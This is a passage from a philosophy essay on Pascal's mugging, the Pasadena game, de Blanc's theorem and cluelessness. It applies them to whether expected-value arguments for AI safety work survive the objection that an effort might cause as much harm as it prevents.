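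*Exchange paradox* describes the same problem in a puzzle about two players who each hold an envelope of money. The game is symmetric, yet whatever amount a player finds in his envelope, he calculates that he can expect to gain by swapping. The paper argues that these calculations give neither player a reason to swap, because the decision has to rest on the sum of all the expectations, and that sum doesn't converge. Grouping the terms in different ways produces "an illusion of convergence" that favours one player or the other.

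In 2004 Nover and Hájek built a whole game around this difficulty, the Pasadena game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the stake is 2^n/n dollars, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. Multiplying each stake by its probability, 1/2^n, gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If the player instead adds one gain, then two losses, then one gain, and so on, the sum is about 0.35. Reordering the terms can produce any other total without changing the coin, the payoffs or the probabilities, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. The player can add gains until the sum passes the chosen total, then add losses until it drops below, and keep alternating. Because the terms shrink toward zero, the sum closes in on that total.

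Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) lists the Pasadena game and Pascal's mugging among the cases against ranking options by expected value, and proposes stochastic dominance as the general rule instead. He proves that when an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of her choice, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value stochastically dominate their alternatives. Dominance is harder to achieve when the advantage depends on a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. Tarsney's rule therefore often permits Pascal to refuse the mugger even if a is larger than b, but it doesn't recommend refusing, whereas Hiller and Hasan want classical decision theory to recommend it.

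De Blanc's 2007 theorem gives a reason to doubt that Pascal's own probabilities are better behaved than those in the Pasadena game. He considers an action that the agent has never tried, numbers the possible programs, and defines B(x) as the largest output that any program up to number x gives for that action. Like the busy beaver numbers, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. From each program that gives an output, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed so far, but on which the untried action leads to an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. He assumes that the probabilities of these hypotheses can't fall faster than some computable function, while the largest utilities grow at least as fast as B. So for infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value,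 and an expected utility sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

The terms of the Pasadena game shrink, so their sum converges if the player adds them in the order of the tosses, but the sum of De Blanc's terms doesn't converge in any order. Comparing paying with refusing one hypothesis at a time wouldn't help Pascal either, because the construction is easy to adapt so that the vast reward follows only if he pays, or only if he refuses. That leaves infinitely many large terms on each side, like the halves in the earlier example. A commenter under *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* raised this problem informally. A victim who takes the offer seriously also has to consider whether he could talk the mugger into giving more, and whether another mugger around the corner would give him 4^^^4 utils for his last five dollars. Hiller and Hasan bring in other muggers to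 restore the balance, but an endless supply of them keeps the sum from converging.

In 2009 de Blanc extended the result to policies for acting over time. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined, and if utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc thought this was perhaps his most questionable assumption, comparing it to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. The assumption fits Bostrom's Pascal fairly well, since he wants happy days for himself, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's victim, who would never perceive the 3^^^^3 people. Without this assumption, de Blanc says, whether expected utilities converge depends on the utility function.

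He suggests bounding utility, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, or considering a smaller set of hypotheses. Hiller and Hasan would find it hard to accept the smaller set, because they count the colleagues' rewards for the reason that nothing metaphysically possible has a probability of zero.

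## Does cancellation undermine expected-value arguments about AI risk?

The expected-value argument for trying to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on both the probability that AI causes one and the probability that a particular person's or project's effort changes the outcome. These probabilities can differ greatly. Critics sometimes dismiss such efforts as a response to a Pascal's mugging because the argument combines enormous stakes with a small chance of making a difference.

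Many people who build AI do not think the first probability is tiny. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He considers current risks low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026). Hubinger was backing up Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company over the danger of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the surge of attention that followed in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026).

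Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and Axios calls such warnings impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating to raise their valuations. But even a tenth of his figure, 1%, is a hundred trillion times the probability that Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise in Bostrom's dialogue.

In a 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objected to the assumption that any argument involving a huge payoff shares the wager's flaw. He thought the wager fails because its probability is tiny and its mirror hypotheses are just as likely, not because its payoff is huge. *Pascal's Mugging*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly holds that the case for AI safety research is not fundamentally different from more mundane arguments.

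That leaves the second probability, which may well be tiny. For example, if 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. The cancellation reply applies here, because an effort to prevent a disaster might also help cause one.

### Eight billion lives at one in a million

Suppose a donor can give a sum of money either to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives or to an AI safety project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If the project can only help, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the charity.

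Suppose the project might also cause a disaster that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If the chance of that is 0.9 in a million, the net reduction in risk is 0.1 in a million, which saves 800 lives in expectation, and the donor should choose the charity. If the chance is 0.8 in a million, the project saves 1,600 lives in expectation and the donor should choose the project. If it is 1.2 in a million, the project causes 1,600 deaths in expectation, and the donor would have a reason to pay to stop it.

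The project and the charity have equal expected value when the project's chance of causing a disaster is 0.875 in a million. At that point, the project helps in slightly more than 53% of the cases in which it makes any difference. So the donor needs to know a little about whether the project is more likely to help or to cause a disaster.

The balance is much less easily tipped here than in the mugging, because the donor's margin is 12.5%, compared with Pascal's 1%. Nobody can narrow the donor's margin by announcing a larger number, because the number of people alive is fixed. Someone who says that the project's good and bad effects cancel is making a claim about how the project works, and needs evidence for it.

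### Does AI safety work have a mirror?

A contributor called Sanjay looked for such evidence in *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanjay proposed that an argument for an action should be ignored as a Pascal's mugging if its reasoning seems to support an incompatible action equally well. The original mugger's argument can be ignored on this test because of the mirror hypothesis, which Sanjay pictures as an unseen "anti-mugger".

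Sanjay then applied the test to AI safety, using the numbers of an imagined sceptic. The sceptic gives human-level AI a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years, thinks humanity would probably not survive it without a solution to the alignment problem, and puts the loss from extinction at 10^20 lives. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of more than 50 million lives. But research so far ahead of the technology might do harm by accidentally speeding up AI development, misdirecting the field, or building in the ethics of 2022, which might later turn out to be flawed. Sanjay concluded that on these assumptions the work fails the test, because nobody could act usefully on the risk. The one in a trillion estimate is badly out of date, but the worry about doing harm doesn't depend on it.

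One commenter replied that people who try to increase something are, other things equal, more likely to increase it than to decrease it. A robber with a gun might intend to shoot only victims who hand over their wallets, but that is less likely than the reverse, so it makes sense to hand the wallet over. This is a fair starting point for AI safety too, and the project in the example needs to help only a little more often than it harms. Still, other things may not be equal when the same research makes a system both safer and easier to sell. Another commenter pointed out how cheap good intentions are. Anyone who refuses to give a wallet to "Trass, the Tin-and-Brass God of Mugging" could also claim to be working against existential catastrophe, and so to be more likely to prevent one. (That commenter agreed that AI safety work generally makes AI safer.)

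When others objected that the real mugger is more credible than an imaginary one, Sanjay answered that whoever invents the anti-mugger can make its reward large enough to compensate. A commenter replied that this proves too much, since one could equally imagine a demon who will torture everyone on Earth if you donate to an animal charity, and then no donation would ever be justified. The objection seems decisive, because if a mirror hypothesis can have any payoff its inventor likes, the same reasoning undermines the case for wearing seatbelts as well as the case for AI safety research.

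Another example in the post connects the two probabilities. A prophet with a perfect record predicts that a country will probably explode unless everyone stamps the correct foot, but nobody knows which foot that is. Sanjay treated a campaign to stamp the left foot as a mugging, since it was as likely to destroy the country as to save it. But a commenter pointed out that if the country otherwise has a 70% to 90% chance of exploding, a 50% chance is an improvement. Likewise, an AI policy that gave us a 50% chance of survival would be reckless if the risk without it were 10%, but worth considering if that risk were 80%.

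### When the evidence conflicts

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about consequences in *Cluelessness* (2016). One is simple cluelessness, which everyone who acts faces. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, which may change when the driver conceives a child and therefore which child is born, and that child may grow up to be a tyrant. Walking past the stranger could have the same result. The agent has no reason to think a tyrant more likely in either case, and Greaves thinks it reasonable to treat the two chances as equal. McCabe's keyboard is another example of simple cluelessness.

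In complex cluelessness, the agent has conflicting reasons that are hard to weigh against each other. Greaves's examples include how saving lives now will affect the size of the population later, and whether that effect will be good or bad. The principle of indifference doesn't apply because the evidence isn't symmetrical.

Much AI safety work fits the second description. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent an accident. It may also make the model more profitable and so speed up the race to build a more dangerous one. These effects work through different mechanisms, so it would be a coincidence if they were equally strong, and good evidence for both doesn't show that they cancel out.

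When the reasons conflict, the donor may only be able to say that the chance of causing a disaster is between 0.5 and 1.5 in a million. The project's expected effect could then be anywhere from 4,000 lives saved to 4,000 lives lost. A small certain benefit cannot settle the matter, just as the single util in Pascal's wallet could not.

Better information could settle it, and might be worth a great deal. Suppose the donor thinks the figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in a million. The project's expected value is then zero, so the donor should give to the charity and save 1,000 lives. If the donor could first find out which figure was correct, they would fund the project in the good case and the charity in the bad one, saving 2,500 lives on average, so the information is worth 1,500 lives. Sanjay allowed for this too, noting that the people in the stamping example could ask the prophet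 about the other foot.

Anthony DiGiovanni takes a more pessimistic view in a series of posts on "unawareness" (2025). An action has many consequences that nobody has thought of or that people can describe only vaguely, so an altruist can't list all the possibilities to weigh. DiGiovanni argues that this makes the comparison of expected values indeterminate, and that we can't legitimately assume the missing possibilities cancel. Hiller and Hasan's many-muggers reply also depends on possibilities that Pascal left out, but they expect those possibilities to restore the balance. If DiGiovanni's argument works, it counts against the charity as well as the AI project, because saving 1,000 lives also has consequences that nobody has listed.

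### Inside the companies or outside them

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether safety-minded researchers should work at the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urges them to leave. He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting, and says that his non-profit, LawZero, and others like it need time and "people like you".

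Joe Carlsmith had made an opposing case a year earlier in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explains his decision to work on the document describing how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He accepts that the company intensifies the race, shortens the time to prepare and may itself deploy something catastrophic. But he also thinks a frontier company is unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as demonstrating good ways to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that one person's work there could do good even if the company as a whole did harm.

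Carlsmith and Bengio roughly agree on the first probability. Carlsmith thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He would like the world to stop all of them until somebody has one. He disagrees with Bengio about whether a researcher's effort helps or harms, and he mentions the "sign-uncertainty" that affects most action on AI.

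Neither of them treats the chances of helping and harming as equal. They point to questions that people can investigate, such as whether a safety team delays a release, or whether a company replaces those who leave with people who care less about safety. A researcher who remains unsure can also look for work that is more clearly beneficial. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An outside evaluator might still do harm, for instance by reassuring the public too soon, but it adds less to that competition than a company that builds the models.

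### A pint of beer and ten quadrillion lives

So far the stakes have been the 8 billion people now alive. Many arguments for reducing existential risk also include future people, which brings the numbers closer to the mugger's. In Dylan Balfour's dialogue about this, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), a mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and shows him academic estimates that the Earth could support ten quadrillion more lives. He then claims that a secret organisation is preparing a plague. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines, but its vaccine plant will lose power unless someone spends another £2 on beer.

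Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million. The pint therefore has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, which is ten lives in expectation. When Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason, the mugger lets him divide the total by 100. A tenth of a life is still worth a pint. (The mugger calls this 200 days, but at the 20,000 days per life he assumes, it is 2,000.)

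Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, even without a mugger. If he drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop's orange packaging makes customers slightly more irritable, and one day an irritable politician might start a war. He suggests that these risks balance out, or that since nobody can measure them, he may as well treat them as equal. The mugger answers that having a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and that the smallest difference is enough to decide between the shops.

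Hiller and Hasan say in a footnote that their argument answers Balfour only insofar as the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical counterparts. They believe at least some do, and they reject his conclusion, but they leave their reasons for another occasion. Their own distinction between a blow to the head and a reward from the Seventh Dimension makes that rejection harder to defend. Vaccines and car crashes don't violate the causal order, so Pascal can't dismiss them as he dismissed magic. The shops may come close to simple cluelessness, because anyone can keep inventing stories for either side. The pint is less evenly balanced, since the mugger has described how it could help and nobody has described how it could do harm.

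Counting future people also makes the donor's choice more sensitive to small differences between the project's chances of averting and causing disaster. With ten quadrillion lives at stake instead of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million chance of averting disaster is worth 10 billion lives in expectation. The 1,000 lives saved by the charity then decide the choice only if the two chances match to within one part in ten million.

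### Effects after a billion years

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues against counting the most distant part of these stakes. He claims that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. Two of his three arguments bear directly on cancellation.

One is about cluelessness. To illustrate it, Schwitzgebel constructs a calculation in favour of nuclear war, which he doesn't endorse. Suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction per century, and a war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone but would frighten the survivors into lowering the risk to 1.9%. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. He argues that people can easily invent such stories about the distant future and attach numbers to them, but have no good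 way to tell which are right.

Schwitzgebel recognizes that nearly equal probabilities of good and bad effects aren't enough for cancellation. If they were 50.1% and 49.9%, the longtermist could multiply the difference by trillions of lives and win the argument. He therefore suggests that the probabilities should perhaps be exactly equal, or that expected-value calculations don't work this far into the future. The first suggestion faces the same objection as the cancellation reply, since his stories give conflicting reasons, which don't show that the probabilities are exactly equal. The second avoids that objection by giving up the calculation that Hiller and Hasan want to preserve.

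Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument works even if an action's possible good and bad effects don't cancel. For an action today to produce a trillion extra lives after a billion years, a long chain of events must go right, and any break in it wipes out the benefit. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of becoming almost completely safe if it survives the next 10,000 years, and that afterwards there is only a 1% chance per million years that something undoes the good. The chance of the good then lasting a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Together with the initial 1%, this reduces the action's expected benefit by a factor of more than two million. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion lives would then be worth less than half a life, but the same chance of ten quadrillion lives would still be worth about 4,300. Schwitzgebel thinks even these assumptions are far too generous, and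 that the true odds shrink faster than the imagined benefit grows.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions may wash out, by fading or becoming unpredictable, but they point out that some states of the world tend to persist. Extinction is the clearest example, because an extinct species stays extinct. Preventing it can therefore have a lasting effect even if later generations don't carry on the same plan. This is a good reason to think that an action can change the chance of a lasting future, though survivors can still die out later.

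Richard Yetter Chappell's *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) answers an earlier blog post in which Schwitzgebel argued that humanity can't survive a million years at a risk of 1% per century. Chappell finds this and Schwitzgebel's other objections interesting but unpersuasive. If the risk never falls, the chance of surviving that long is indeed only about 2 in 10^44. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the risk soon drops almost to zero, the overall chance of surviving is also about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the expected value then comes from the possibility of lasting safety, even if that possibility is unlikely.

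The third argument is that if an action has even a slight chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, its total expected value is undefined. A 0.1% credence that the universe allows such effects would be enough. Unlike the other two arguments, this one doesn't depend on what we know about the future. If it succeeds, it applies as much to donations to ordinary charities as to donations to AI projects, unless the donor stops counting effects at some point.

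Schwitzgebel is willing to leave the distant future out of the calculation. He thinks people can still make humble guesses about the next few hundred or even thousand years, and that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over that period. He also thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously because of its possible effects on our grandchildren. The donor with 8 billion lives at stake can therefore accept his conclusion about the distant future without changing any figure in the calculation.
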